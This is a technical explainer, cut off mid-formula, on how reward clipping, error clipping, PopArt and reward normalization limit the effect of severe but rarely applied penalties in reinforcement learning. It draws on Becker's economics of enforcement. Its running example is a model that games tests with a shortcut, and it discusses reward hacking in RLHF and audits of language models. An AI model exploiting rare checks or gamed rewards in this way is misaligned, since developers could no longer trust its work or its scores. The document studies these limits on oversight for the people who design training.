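# Reward clipping and normalization as limits on penalties in reinforcement learning

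## Severe penalties, rare checks and how a reward changes a model

Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error. The model acts, a program or a person gives the result a score called the reward, and a training procedure makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers use it to train game-playing programs and robots, and in the later stages of training the language models behind chatbots and coding agents. A developer who wants less of some behaviour can subtract a penalty from its reward. But many training systems clip or rescale the reward, or values computed from it, before updating the model, so a penalty of 1,000,000 may change the model no more than a penalty of 1. This matters most to anyone who hopes to check a model only occasionally and make up for it with severe penalties, an idea that economists first worked out for human offenders.

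### Becker's trade-off and the maximal fine

The modern form of the idea goes back to *Crime and Punishment*, a 1968 essay by the economist Gary Becker (reprinted as Becker, 1974). Becker assumed that a person commits an offence when its expected utility exceeds what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. Let g be the gain from the offence, q the probability that the enforcer catches it (the checking rate) and F the penalty. The threat deters a risk-neutral offender, one who cares only about averages, when the expected penalty exceeds the gain, or qF > g.

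Becker's measure of social loss adds up the net damage from offences, the cost of catching and convicting offenders, and the cost of the punishments themselves. Police, judges and juries cost money, but a fine costs society almost nothing because it only transfers money. If the enforcer halves the probability of conviction, q, and doubles the fine, F, the product qF stays the same, so risk-neutral offenders behave as before while policing costs less. The enforcer can repeat this, and Becker concluded that with such offenders the loss is smallest when the probability of conviction is "arbitrarily close to zero" and the fine is high enough to compensate. He thought this might explain why eighteenth- and nineteenth-century Anglo-Saxon countries punished severely but caught few offenders.

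Becker set no formal ceiling on the fine, but Polinsky and Shavell (2005), in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, assume that it cannot exceed the offender's wealth. They show that if the fine is below that ceiling, the state can raise it and spend less on detection while keeping the expected fine, qF, constant. Behaviour does not change and the state saves money, so a fine below the ceiling is never optimal. This is the "maximal fine" result. Hylton (2018), in *Whom Should We Punish, and How?*, notes that Becker's policy is also called "boil in oil".

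Economists have raised many objections. Becker pointed out that the result fails for offenders who like risk, because they respond more to the probability of conviction than to the size of the penalty. The best q and F are then both positive and finite. He thought the available evidence on major felonies suggested that offenders do respond this way. For offenders who dislike risk, Polinsky and Shavell show that a huge fine heavily burdens the few people who pay it, and the best fine is generally below the maximum. Judges and juries may also refuse to convict when the punishment seems grossly excessive. Severe penalties can also weaken marginal deterrence, a problem Hylton traces to Jeremy Bentham. If purse-snatching and murder both carry the death penalty, the purse-snatcher has little reason to leave the victim alive.

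Most of these limits seem, at first sight, not to apply to someone who trains an AI system. The designer can easily subtract a larger number, the model has no wealth to run out of, no jury has to convict it, and a training procedure that averages rewards looks like the risk-neutral offender of the textbook. Marginal deterrence does carry over, since a designer who subtracts the same enormous number for every violation gives the model no reason to prefer small ones. Careful checking, however, is expensive. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes how AI agents now produce intermediate actions and outputs faster than their users can meaningfully review them. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which applies Becker's model to a language model that solves problems and a second one that audits it, calls human monitors costly. A companion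 post by one of the co-authors, *alignment as equilibrium design*, likens the full resolution of a flagged answer to a human trial. It is therefore tempting to check one answer in a hundred, or in ten thousand, and make the penalty very severe.

### A shortcut that pays 1

A small example makes the arithmetic concrete. A model can do a task honestly, for a reward of 0, or take a shortcut, for a reward of 1. The shortcut might be a program that passes the tests without solving the problem. A check catches the shortcut with probability q = 0.01 and subtracts F = 200. An uncaught shortcut therefore earns 1, a caught one earns 1 − 200 = −199, and on average the shortcut is worth

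1 − qF = 1 − 0.01 × 200 = −1.

Honest work, at 0, wins. Other pairs of q and F give the same average:

| Checking rate q | Penalty size F | Average worth of the shortcut | Shortcuts per penalty, on average | Standard deviation of the shortcut's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 20 | −1 | 10 | 6 |
| 0.01 | 200 | −1 | 100 | 19.9 |
| 0.0001 | 20,000 | −1 | 10,000 | 200 |

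Becker's risk-neutral offender would treat all four rows alike, and an enforcer who pays for checks would choose the last. The right-hand columns suggest why the rows may affect a model in training differently. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained language models with qF fixed at 1 and found that frequent mild audits worked better than rare severe ones.

### From a reward to a changed model

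A model's policy is the rule by which it acts. The policy gives each possible action a probability in every situation, or state. In a language model, an action can be the next fragment of text or a whole answer. An episode is one run of the task from start to finish.

Rewards may arrive at several points in an episode, so the training procedure needs a way to add them up. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines the return G as the sum of the rewards from some moment onward, in which every further step of delay multiplies a reward once more by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

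G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

In Murphy's example, with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 counts as 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17. Penalties shrink in the same way. If the shortcut is rewarded at once but the check comes 100 steps later, the factor is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37, and the penalty of 200 counts as 73. The shortcut's expected value is then 1 − 0.73 = +0.27, which makes it better than honest work. Hylton notes that Bentham and his predecessor Cesare Beccaria both wanted harsher punishment where more time passes between the offence and the punishment. In this example, F would have to exceed about 273 to make honest work the better choice again. Designers of tasks with a known, fixed length can avoid the problem by setting γ to 1.

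The value function V(s) is the average return that the current policy earns from state s onward. Training systems usually have to estimate it with a neural network, which learns from the returns it observes. It serves as a yardstick, or baseline. The advantage of an action is the return that followed it minus the value of the state in which the model took it:

A = G − V(s).

If a model picks the shortcut half the time, its average return is −0.5, halfway between the shortcut's expected return of −1 and honest work's 0. Honest work then has an advantage of +0.5, a caught shortcut has −198.5, and an uncaught shortcut has +1.5. The shortcut therefore has a higher advantage than honest work 99 times out of 100, and only the penalty in the remaining case makes it worse on average.

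What remains is to turn advantages into a different model. A neural network contains a long list of adjustable numbers, its parameters, which the formulas below call θ. The gradient of a quantity gives, for every parameter, how fast that quantity rises when the parameter rises. The plainest policy-gradient method, Ronald Williams's REINFORCE algorithm of 1992, takes the gradient of the logarithm of the chosen action's probability, multiplies it by the advantage, and moves the parameters that way:

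θ ← θ + α × A × ∇ log π(a | s).

Here π(a | s) is the probability of action a in state s, ∇ is the gradient, and α is the learning rate, a small number that scales the step. A positive advantage makes the action more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) compares the method to supervised learning in which the model's own past actions are the correct answers, each weighted by how well it turned out. In practice, the system averages the updates from a batch of many episodes before it changes the parameters.

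*An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) explains that subtracting a baseline from the return makes individual updates less erratic without changing the average update, provided the baseline does not depend on the action. For simplicity, the calculations below set the baseline to zero and use the return as the advantage.

### Ten times the penalty, ten times the push

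The advantage is a multiplier in the formula, and nothing limits its size. The thesis *Towards Causal Credit Assignment* (2022) points out that the size of the return directly scales the change in the parameters. The change also depends on the current probability of the action.

Suppose the model has a single parameter θ and takes the shortcut with probability 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). At θ = 0 it takes the shortcut half the time, and the gradient of the log-probability of the shortcut is 0.5. With a learning rate of 0.01, an uncaught shortcut moves θ by 0.01 × 0.5 × 1 = +0.005, which raises the probability of the shortcut from 50% to 50.1%. A caught one moves θ by 0.01 × 0.5 × (−199) = −0.995, which lowers the probability from 50% to 27% in a single step.

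If F rises from 200 to 2,000, the penalty's own share of the push on the parameter goes from −1 to −10, and the probability of the shortcut drops from 50% to about 0.005%. With F at 1,000,000, the share is −5,000, and the probability is too small for ordinary computer arithmetic to represent. In this bare form of reinforcement learning, the penalty's effect on the parameter grows in proportion to F without limit, although its effect on the probability flattens out because a probability cannot fall below zero.

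Averaged over many episodes, the plain update also reproduces Becker's trade-off. When the model takes the shortcut with probability x, the average push per episode is

α × x(1 − x) × (1 − qF),

and q and F appear only as a product. At x = 0.5 that comes to −0.0025, whichever row of the table the designer picks.

### Only the penalties that occur

Becker's offender knows q and F at least roughly, so a sanction can deter him even if it is never imposed. In training through rewards, by contrast, a penalty such as "subtract 200 if caught" has no effect on the parameters until an episode in the batch triggers it. Agarwal and colleagues accordingly call a model "incentivized" toward a behaviour only when the training signal raises the probability of that behaviour, whether or not the model reasons about rewards. The companion post describes this as selection pressure over policies.

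A batch of 200 episodes might include 100 in which the model takes the shortcut. If the check catches exactly one of them, the other 99 push θ up by 0.495 in total and the caught one pushes it down by 0.995. The average over the batch is then −0.0025, which matches the formula. But the check catches exactly one in only about 37% of such batches. In another 37% it catches none, so all 100 shortcuts push θ up and the update makes the shortcut more likely, however large F is. In the remaining 26% it catches two or more, and the push down is several times larger than average. REINFORCE's estimates are correct on average but noisy, and *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* says it may need a large number of episodes for that reason.

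Rarer checks make this worse. With q = 0.0001 and F = 20,000, a training run with 5,000 shortcuts has a 61% chance of containing no penalty. Such a run is identical to one in which the designer never wrote a penalty. Penalties also become rarer as the model learns to avoid the shortcut. Once it takes the shortcut in only 1% of episodes, a checking rate of 0.01 yields about one penalty per 10,000 episodes.

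A language model may have read about audits and fines, and a sentence about them in its instructions could change how it acts. That influence comes from the text the model reads, whereas the reward changes the model only after it has acted.

### The stages a penalty passes through

Real systems add a good deal of machinery to the plain update. A common choice is proximal policy optimization, or PPO, a policy-gradient algorithm from 2017. Its published description leaves out much of what the code does to the numbers, and ICLR Blog Track's *The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2022) fills in the gaps from the official program. In a system of this kind a penalty passes through seven stages:

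1. Reward: the scoring program subtracts F, and the caught shortcut's reward goes from 1 to −199.
2. Value target: the penalty enters the number that the value function learns to predict.
3. Advantage: the program compares what happened with what the value function predicted. PPO then subtracts the mean of the advantages and divides by their standard deviation, separately for each minibatch, a small random portion of the batch.
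4. Policy objective: the program combines the advantages with the probabilities of the actions into one quantity that training tries to increase.
5. Gradient: differentiation turns the objective into a proposed direction and length of change for all the parameters together.
6. Optimizer step: a further rule, usually one called Adam, converts the gradient and the learning rate into the actual change. In the official PPO code for Atari games the learning rate starts at 0.00025 and falls steadily to zero.
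7. Behaviour: the new parameters give new probabilities, and the next batch of episodes comes from the changed policy.

The second and third stages are linked. PPO's code calculates the advantage first, then adds the old prediction back to it to get the value target. This link matters when a penalty comes late, because PPO uses generalized advantage estimation, which weights a surprise k steps later by (γλ)^k, where λ is a second number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, a penalty of 200 that arrives 100 steps after the shortcut adds only about −0.4 to the shortcut's advantage directly. The rest can reach the shortcut only once the value function has learned to predict the penalty from the states that follow the shortcut. Anything that limits the value target therefore also limits how much of a late penalty reaches the action that caused it.

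The penalty size F is the number the designer subtracts from the reward. The effective penalty is what remains of F after clipping, normalization and the optimizer have acted on it. The two are equal in the plain update, but elsewhere they can differ greatly. The effective penalty determines whether training favours honest work over the shortcut. If the shortcut gains 1 and the checking rate q is 0.01, the effective penalty must exceed 1/q = 100 for training to favour honest work. If F is 200 but the effective penalty is only 50, the shortcut is worth 1 − 0.01 × 50 = +0.5, so training favours the shortcut.

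A smaller penalty can still outweigh the gain from the shortcut if both shrink by the same factor. Dividing every reward by 200 reduces the penalty to 1 and the gain to 0.005, so their ratio is unchanged, and a larger learning rate would restore the original size of the updates. Capping the penalty while leaving the gain alone changes which behaviour earns more reward on average, and adjusting the learning rate cannot reverse that change.

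## Clipping the reward itself

Reward clipping can shrink a penalty as soon as the scoring program assigns it. It replaces any reward outside a fixed range with the nearest end of that range, so with a range of −1 to 1, a reward of −200 becomes −1. The practice spread with DQN (deep Q-network), a DeepMind program that learned to play Atari 2600 games from the screen image.

### What DQN clipped and why

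In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) wanted one program to learn seven games with the same network and settings, but the games' scoring scales differ widely. A point in Pong is worth 1, while a single ghost in Ms. Pac-Man can be worth 1,600, so a learning rate that suits Pong would produce very large updates in Ms. Pac-Man. During training they therefore set every positive reward to 1 and every negative reward to −1, and left zeros unchanged. This limited the size of the updates and made it easier to use one learning rate for all the games. They acknowledged the drawback that the agent cannot tell a large reward from a small one. Measured by unclipped game scores, their agent, DQN, beat all earlier learning methods on six of the seven games.

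A later version, published in 2015, clipped a further quantity. DQN has no separate policy and calculates no advantages. It learns an action value Q(s, a), a prediction of the return that follows action a in state s, and usually takes the action with the highest prediction. After each step it compares that prediction with a value target, which consists of the reward r it has just received plus the discounted best prediction for the next state s′. The difference is the temporal-difference error:

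δ = r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a).

Training then moves the prediction in proportion to δ. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues, 2016) reports that the 2015 version clipped both the rewards and δ to the range from −1 to 1.

Clipping δ amounts to changing the loss, the quantity that training is meant to minimize. The usual loss is δ², whose slope is 2δ, so the slope is 200 times as steep for an error of 200 as for an error of 1. *Robust Losses for Learning Value Functions* (Patterson, Liao and White, 2022) defines the Huber function as δ² when |δ| is at most a threshold τ, and 2τ|δ| − τ² otherwise. Its slope is 2δ within the threshold and 2τ or −2τ beyond it. This is twice the clipped error, and the factor of two can be absorbed into the learning rate. Programmers therefore often describe error clipping as "using a Huber loss". Patterson and colleagues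 consider this description loose because the value target contains the network's own predictions, which the update treats as fixed, and the procedure as a whole does not minimize any known loss.

### The penalty of 200 becomes 1

In the running example, with q = 0.01 and F = 200, the penalty may arrive as a reward of its own, say at a later step when the check takes place. Clipping then turns −200 into −1 and leaves the gain of 1 untouched. Ignoring discounting, the shortcut is now worth

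1 − 0.01 × 1 = +0.99

where it was worth −1 before. Honest work still earns 0, so the best policy has flipped from never taking the shortcut to always taking it. In the plain policy-gradient update, a model that takes the shortcut half the time used to receive an average push of −0.0025 per episode. It now receives about +0.0025, almost the same push in the wrong direction. A penalty of 1,000,000 would give the same result, and so would a penalty of 1.

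The result changes slightly if the program subtracts the penalty from the gain before clipping. A caught shortcut then has a single reward of −199, which is clipped to −1, so being caught lowers the reward by 2, from +1 to −1. The shortcut is worth 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−1) = +0.98, and training still favours it.

More generally, let g be the gain and let −F_max be the lowest reward that the clipping allows. A penalty that arrives separately has an effective size of F or F_max, whichever is smaller, and the shortcut is worth

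g − q × min(F, F_max).

This is negative only if q × min(F, F_max) exceeds g. Since the minimum can never be larger than F_max, no penalty of any size deters the shortcut unless

q > g / F_max.

When gain and penalty share one reward, the same reasoning gives q > g / (g + F_max). For a gain of 1:

| Lowest reward allowed | Required checking rate, penalty as a separate reward | Required checking rate, penalty and gain in one reward |
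|---|---|---|
| −1 | more than 100% (impossible) | more than 50% |
| −10 | more than 10% | more than 9.1% |
| −100 | more than 1% | more than 0.99% |
| −1,000 | more than 0.1% | more than 0.0999% |

F_max limits the penalty, just as the offender's wealth limits the fine in Polinsky and Shavell's model. DQN clips rewards to between -1 and 1, so if a shortcut gains 1 and the penalty is given separately, even a check that catches every shortcut can only reduce the shortcut's value to 0, the same as honest work.

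Only the ratio between g and F_max matters, so the designer has one fairly easy solution, which is to scale down all rewards before clipping them. Dividing them by 200 puts both the gain of 0.005 and the caught shortcut's −0.995 inside the range, and the shortcut is then worth −0.005. This fails with the 2013 rule, which uses only the sign and would turn 0.005 back into 1. Some current software still clips by sign. A reply in *PPO.train incorrect result*, a thread on the Ray project's forum, explains that setting clip_rewards to True in Ray's reinforcement learning library turns every reward into −1, 0 or 1.

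The limit applies to each reward separately, not to the episode's total, so a designer could spread a large penalty over many steps at −1 each. Discounting caps the size of that total penalty at 1/(1 − γ), or 100 when γ is 0.99, even if the −1s never end. At a checking rate of 0.01 the penalty has to exceed 100, so in this example even an endless penalty would be too small.

### Clipping the error can hide a rare penalty too

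Reward clipping changes the objective, the quantity that the best policy maximizes. Error clipping leaves the rewards alone and limits only how far one observation can move a prediction. If a penalty follows every time, error clipping only slows learning. For example, if every shortcut earns −199, the prediction starts at 0 and the learning rate is 0.01, the prediction comes within 1 of the true value after about 530 updates without clipping. With clipping, it falls by 0.01 per update and takes 19,800 updates to get that close. In both cases, though, the prediction is negative after the first update, which is enough for DQN to prefer honest work.

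A penalty that strikes at random is another matter. Leave the rewards unclipped, cut only the errors to ±1, and let v be the predicted value of the shortcut. An uncaught shortcut gives an error of 1 − v. A caught one gives −199 − v, which clipping reduces to −1. The prediction stops moving when the two kinds of update cancel out:

0.99 × (1 − v) = 0.01 × 1, so v ≈ 0.99.

The true average is −1, but the program learns almost exactly the value it would have learned with clipped rewards, so it takes the shortcut. Squared errors lead a prediction to the average outcome, while clipped errors pull it towards the typical outcome, which here is that nobody catches the shortcut. For very large penalties, the prediction turns negative only if q exceeds g / (g + τ), the same condition as for a clipped single reward with τ in place of F_max.

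The example is solvable because it ends after one step. For DQN in general, Patterson and colleagues say it is an open question where the clipped update ends up. They attribute the difficulty to applying the Huber function to each sampled error before averaging, which gives a different result from averaging first. Their method instead applies the function to the average error in each state. If the program can store a separate value for every state, the solution is then the true expected return, which is −1 in this example.

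The method is meant to protect predictions from rare, extreme outcomes. In one test problem, the first state ends the episode with a reward of −1,000 one time in a hundred, and otherwise leads into a long random walk with ordinary returns. Under a squared error, that one state can take up much of the network's limited capacity and worsen its predictions for other states. Reducing the influence of such outliers makes sense for most purposes, but a designer who checks behavior rarely and penalizes violations heavily is relying on them.

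### What happened in the Atari games

Van Hasselt and colleagues point out that if most rewards lie outside the clipping range, an agent with clipped rewards learns to maximize the frequency of rewards rather than their sum. To test this, they trained three versions of a DQN variant on 57 Atari games: one with the usual clipping, one without clipping of rewards or errors, and one that replaced clipping with PopArt, which rescales the value targets using running statistics.

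Without clipping, no single learning rate would work well across the games, because the typical length of the gradient varied between them by more than six orders of magnitude. It varied by almost four with clipping and by less than two with PopArt. The informative comparison is therefore between the clipped agent and the PopArt agent. In Ms. Pac-Man, van Hasselt and colleagues put the value of a pellet at 25 points and that of a ghost at 100 or more. The clipped agent showed no preference for ghosts over pellets, while the PopArt agent learned to hunt ghosts and scored higher.

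In Time Pilot, by contrast, the clipped agent scored higher than the PopArt agent. The PopArt agent learned to shoot the mothership quickly, which brings many points and opens the next level. The clipped agent ignored the mothership and shot at anything that moved, a safer strategy that earned more over a whole game. "Learning values across many orders of magnitude" suggests that one reason is that both agents used a discount factor of 0.99 and so looked only about a dozen seconds ahead. The PopArt agent, which received the true rewards, went after the large one within reach and scored less later.

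The PopArt agent did at least as well as the clipped agent on 32 of the 57 games. The median difference was +0.4% and the mean difference +34%, which suggests very large gains on a few games and little difference on the rest. Because the PopArt agent also ran without error clipping, the experiment does not isolate the effect of clipping rewards.

In a second comparison, *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hessel, van Hasselt and colleagues (2019) trained an agent with a separate policy and value function on the Atari games, using clipped rewards, raw rewards, or raw rewards with PopArt. Raw rewards alone again did very poorly, even though the program also clipped gradients and used an optimizer that adjusts for their size. This time clipping did significantly better than PopArt in aggregate. Hessel and colleagues think that counting rewards may be a good strategy in many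 Atari games and may also make learning easier. In some games, such as Centipede, clipping left the agent stuck with a poor policy.

They also ran their agents, without retuning, on 28 simulated control tasks, where the adaptive agent clearly beat the agent with the Atari heuristics. All rewards in those tasks lie between 0 and 1, so clipping at ±1 would not have changed them. The difference must come from something other than clipping, such as the fixed discount factor, the fixed number of times the agent repeated each action, or PopArt's rescaling of small returns.

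Clipping is practical because it takes a single line of code, keeps updates at a manageable size, and often does little harm. Patterson and colleagues give an example in which clipping even a severe penalty does no harm. An agent walks along the edge of a cliff, receiving a reward of −1 for each step and a large negative reward for falling. The agent needs to learn only that stepping off is worse than walking on, so the exact size of the penalty doesn't matter.

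Clipped penalties can still teach an agent not to step off a ledge, because the step leads to a fall every time. If violations are caught only once in 100 times, the agent receives 99 gains and one loss, and clipping makes the loss count no more than a single gain. Clipping also removes marginal deterrence, the use of larger penalties to discourage more serious violations, because penalties of 5 for a small violation and 500 for a serious one both become −1.

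### Bounded rewards for language models

The reward used to train a chatbot often comes from a reward model, a second network that has learned from human preferences to score answers. Its scores have no natural upper or lower limit, and they measure quality imperfectly. During training, the chatbot can find answers that score well without being good, for example by repeating itself or writing at great length, which researchers call reward hacking.

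Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, argue that rewards should be bounded for this reason. Very high scores, they say, lose their connection with real quality. Large rewards also make returns more variable, which makes it harder for the value function to learn and leads to overly aggressive policy updates. Their preferred remedy subtracts the score of a reference answer from the score r of the model's answer and passes the difference through a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve:

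reward = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r − r_ref))).

The sigmoid's output always lies between 0 and 1, and an answer as good as the reference gets 0.5. They trained Gemma2-2B, a small open model, with PPO and then had another model compare its answers with those it gave before reinforcement learning. After an adjustment for length, the version trained with raw scores won 0.1% of the comparisons, and the version trained with the sigmoid won 70.8%.

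The sigmoid also severely limits penalties. Suppose honest work scores the same as the reference answer, the shortcut scores 1 more, and the program subtracts 200 from the raw score when it catches a shortcut. Honest work earns 0.5, an uncaught shortcut earns 0.73, and a caught one earns practically 0. At a checking rate of 0.01, the shortcut's expected reward is about 0.72, well above the 0.5 for honest work. The check would have to catch about 32% of shortcuts before honest work had the higher expected reward. Subtracting the 200 after the sigmoid avoids this problem, but rewards can then fall outside the sigmoid's range of 0 to 1.

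In their most direct test of bounding rewards, Fu and colleagues capped high scores, for instance by replacing every score above 5 with 5. Lower caps reduced reward hacking, but a cap leaves a reward of −200 unchanged, so this result is not evidence for bounding penalties. A designer worried only about inflated scores could therefore cap high rewards and leave penalties unbounded. The argument about the value function does apply to penalties, since a rare −200 makes returns more variable just as a rare +200 would. Fu and colleagues found that the sigmoid helped less with GRPO, which compares several answers to the same prompt and has no value function. This fits their explanation. They tested only on dialogue data, and one of their four base models, Qwen3-4B-Base, showed no clear collapse even with raw rewards.

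Fu and colleagues also tried clipping scores to within one standard deviation of their running mean, but this did not prevent reward hacking, possibly because the ceiling rises with the scores. The floor moves too. Unlike with a fixed range, raising the penalty eventually deters the shortcut, because a larger penalty widens the range. Suppose the running statistics come from shortcuts alone, with q = 0.01. When F = 200, the mean is −1 and the standard deviation is 19.9, so −199 is clipped to −20.9 and the shortcut is worth +0.78. When F = 2,000, the floor drops to about −218 and the shortcut is worth −1.19.

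### What current toolkits do

Open training toolkits mostly let the developer decide whether to clip rewards. TRL, a library from Hugging Face, accepts any reward function that returns a list of numbers, according to *RLOO Trainer*, the documentation of its trainer for a relative of REINFORCE. A developer can therefore set a penalty of 1,000,000. The reference page *rloo trainer* lists an optional setting, reward_clip_range, which clips rewards to a chosen minimum and maximum before the program calculates advantages. If the setting is None, the program doesn't clip rewards at this stage.

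Another toolkit, OpenRLHF, can take its rewards from a trained reward model, a remote server or the developer's own Python function, according to its *RL Training Guide*. Its *Common CLI Options* for version 0.10.2 lists a clipping range and a separate switch for normalization among the reward settings. Anyone relying on a severe penalty should check the values used in that particular run. Even with a range of −10 to 10, which is wider than DQN's, a check would have to catch more than about 9% of shortcuts that gain 1 for the penalty to outweigh the gain.

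Many language models now learn mathematics and programming from a verifier, a program that checks whether an answer is correct. The verifier's rewards need no clipping because the designer has already bounded them. One of Hugging Face's examples gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one; another gives 1 and −1.

With a 0/1 reward, a caught shortcut scores 0, the same as a wrong answer. Suppose honest work solves the problem with probability p, and the shortcut passes unless a check catches it, which happens with probability q. Honest work then earns p on average and the shortcut earns 1 − q, so training favours honest work only if q > 1 − p. If the model solves a problem 60% of the time, the check has to catch more than 40% of shortcuts. If the model solves it 5% of the time, the check has to catch more than 95%. Scoring failures as −1 instead of 0 changes the averages to 2p − 1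 and 1 − 2q but leaves the condition the same. The designer has to add a third, lower score to make a caught shortcut worse than an honest mistake.

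## Rescaling value estimates: PopArt and related methods

A training system can also leave the rewards unchanged and rescale the targets that its value function learns. Van Hasselt and colleagues designed PopArt ("Preserving Outputs Precisely, while Adaptively Rescaling Targets") to do this in place of DQN's reward clipping.

### How PopArt rescales a target

The last layer of a value network is usually linear. It multiplies the features φ(s) that the earlier layers produce by weights w and adds a constant b. PopArt treats the result as a normalized prediction and converts it to ordinary units with a scale σ and a shift μ:

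V(s) = σ × (w·φ(s) + b) + μ.

Each new value target Y then sets off three steps. The program first updates a running mean μ, a running mean of squares ν, and the standard deviation σ that follows from them:

μ′ = (1 − β)μ + βY, ν′ = (1 − β)ν + βY², σ′ = √(ν′ − μ′²).

The number β sets how quickly the statistics change. At β = 0.0001 they reflect roughly the last 10,000 targets.

Changing σ and μ would by itself change every prediction the network makes, so the second step adjusts the last layer to compensate:

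w′ = (σ/σ′)w, b′ = (σb + μ − μ′)/σ′.

Putting these into the formula for V(s) leaves every state's value unchanged. In the third step, the program trains the normalized prediction toward the normalized target, (Y − μ′)/σ′.

Suppose μ = 0, σ = 1 and β = 0.0001, and the target is −199 the first time the agent is caught taking a shortcut. The scale σ rises to 2.23. This would raise a state's estimated value from 0.5 to about 1.09, but the correction to the last layer keeps it at 0.5. The normalized target is −89.3.

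### The bound on a normalized target

A penalty of 2,000 in the same situation gives a normalized target of −99.9, and a penalty of 1,000,000 gives −99.995. Van Hasselt and colleagues prove that the size of a normalized target cannot exceed √((1 − β)/β), which is just under 100 for β = 0.0001.

The proof is short. Let d = Y − μ be the distance of the new target from the old mean. The new mean has already moved a fraction β of the way toward Y, so the remaining distance is (1 − β)d. The new variance works out as (1 − β)(σ² + βd²). Dividing the squared distance by the variance gives

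(1 − β)d² / (σ² + βd²),

and since σ² cannot be negative, this is at most (1 − β)/β. An extreme target inflates the standard deviation that the program divides it by. The result needs no assumption about how the targets are distributed, but it does require the program to update the statistics before it trains on the target.

PopArt's bound affects deterrence differently from clipping, despite the resemblance, because it shrinks gains along with penalties. After the penalty of 1,000,000, σ is about 10,000, so a gain of 1 counts as 0.0001 in normalized units, and the penalty is still a million times the gain. Clipping would have shrunk the penalty but left the gain at 1.

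The same holds once the statistics have settled. If the statistics come from shortcuts with q = 0.01 and F = 200, the mean is −1 and the standard deviation is 19.9. The normalized target is then +0.10 for an uncaught shortcut, −9.95 for a caught one, and +0.05 for honest work. The average target for shortcuts is 0, which is correctly below the target for honest work.

PopArt limits how much large targets disturb the earlier layers. In plain gradient descent on squared errors, updates to the last layer grow in proportion to the targets, but updates to the earlier layers grow with the square of the targets, because both the error and the last layer's weights scale with them. Van Hasselt and colleagues prove that PopArt is equivalent to leaving the last layer's update unchanged and dividing the updates to all earlier layers by σ². The value estimate can therefore still reflect the full penalty,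 and the effective penalty remains F.

### Learning around a rare, very large target

Van Hasselt and colleagues tested Pop-Art on a problem with no rewards or actions. A small network received integers from 0 to 1,023 in binary and had to output their values. Every 1,000th sample was instead 65,535, which is sixteen ones in binary. They compared plain gradient descent, "Art" (normalization without the correction to the last layer) and full Pop-Art, tuning the step sizes for each. They measured the error on every sample before training on it, over 50 runs of 5,000 samples each.

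Plain gradient descent did best with a learning rate of about 0.0003. Larger rates risked a harmful jump when 65,535 appeared, but at this rate the network learned so slowly that its error hardly fell between spikes. Art learned faster, with a rate ten times higher, but its errors rose after each spike because the new scale also changed the outputs for small integers. Pop-Art used the same higher rate without that problem and performed much better than both. It also worked best when its statistics updated very quickly, with β ≈ 0.32, compared with 0.0001 for Art. At that setting, the bound on normalized targets is only about 1.5.

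In the Atari experiments PopArt kept the typical gradient length for 95% of the games between roughly 1 and 20.

The integer test resembles a rare penalty in size and frequency, but the large target always came with the same distinctive input, whereas a random check gives different outcomes for the same action. The test therefore shows that PopArt protects ordinary predictions from a rare large target, but it provides little evidence about how quickly a network learns the average of random outcomes.

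### From values to policies

PopArt began as a method for value functions. In *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt*, Hessel, Soyer and colleagues (2018) extended it to agents with a separate policy by also dividing the advantage by σ. They trained one network on all 57 Atari games at once, with separate statistics for each game. PopArt raised the median score from 59.7% to 110.7% of human performance with clipped rewards, and from 0.3% to 107.0% with unclipped rewards. A control agent with separate value outputs for each game but no normalization did slightly worse than the original agent, so the improvement came from the rescaling.

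Their program updates the statistics after the gradient step, and they found no need to update them before it. The bound therefore does not protect against the first outlier. If σ is 1 when a penalty of 1,000,000 arrives, the program trains on a normalized value of about −1,000,000 and adjusts the scale afterwards.

Updating the statistics first restores the bound, but it can weaken very rare penalties in the policy update. Suppose the shortcut gains 1 but incurs a penalty F of 1,000,000 with probability q = 0.00001, so its expected value is 1 − 10 = −9. Suppose also that nearly every episode takes the shortcut, the baseline is zero, and the statistics are updated with step size β = 0.0001. Each penalty then raises σ to about 10,000 and contributes −100 to the policy update after normalization. The normalized gains grow as σ falls, halving every 14,000 episodes or so. Over the 100,000 shortcuts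 between one penalty and the next, they add up to about +295, so the policy moves toward the shortcut. The penalty would have to be about 3,000,000 to reverse this, instead of the 100,000 at which the shortcut's expected value reaches zero. PopArt therefore preserves the objective only when penalties are frequent enough to keep the scale steady.

A more recent test shows a separate weakness, at small scales. Luo (2026), in *Self-Discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, trained A2C, a simpler relative of PPO, on Catch, a game in which a paddle must catch a falling ball. Luo multiplied all rewards by 0.001, 1 or 1,000 and ran each version 12 times. A score of 0 corresponds to random play and 1 to perfect play:

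| Rewards multiplied by | A2C | A2C with PopArt |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.005 |
| 1 | 0.993 | 0.975 |
| 1,000 | 0.002 | 0.996 |

PopArt helped the agent learn when rewards were very large but not when they were very small. Luo found that σ stayed above the program's minimum throughout, so the minimum did not cause the failure. One possible cause is A2C's entropy bonus, a fixed incentive to act randomly. If PopArt rescaled only the value function, the advantages would have stayed near 0.001, perhaps too small to outweigh a bonus with a coefficient of 0.01.

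If a designer divides all rewards by a large number so that a severe penalty fits inside a clipping range, the agent may stop learning the task. The effect depends on the task. With rewards multiplied by 0.01, Luo's plain A2C kept 77% of its usual reward rate in a small version of the game Breakout and less than 1% in Freeway.

### Running reward scaling in PPO

Many PPO programs rescale the reward before it reaches the value function. They keep a rolling discounted sum of rewards, R ← γR + r, track its variance, and divide each reward by its standard deviation:

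scaled reward = r / √(Var(R) + ε),

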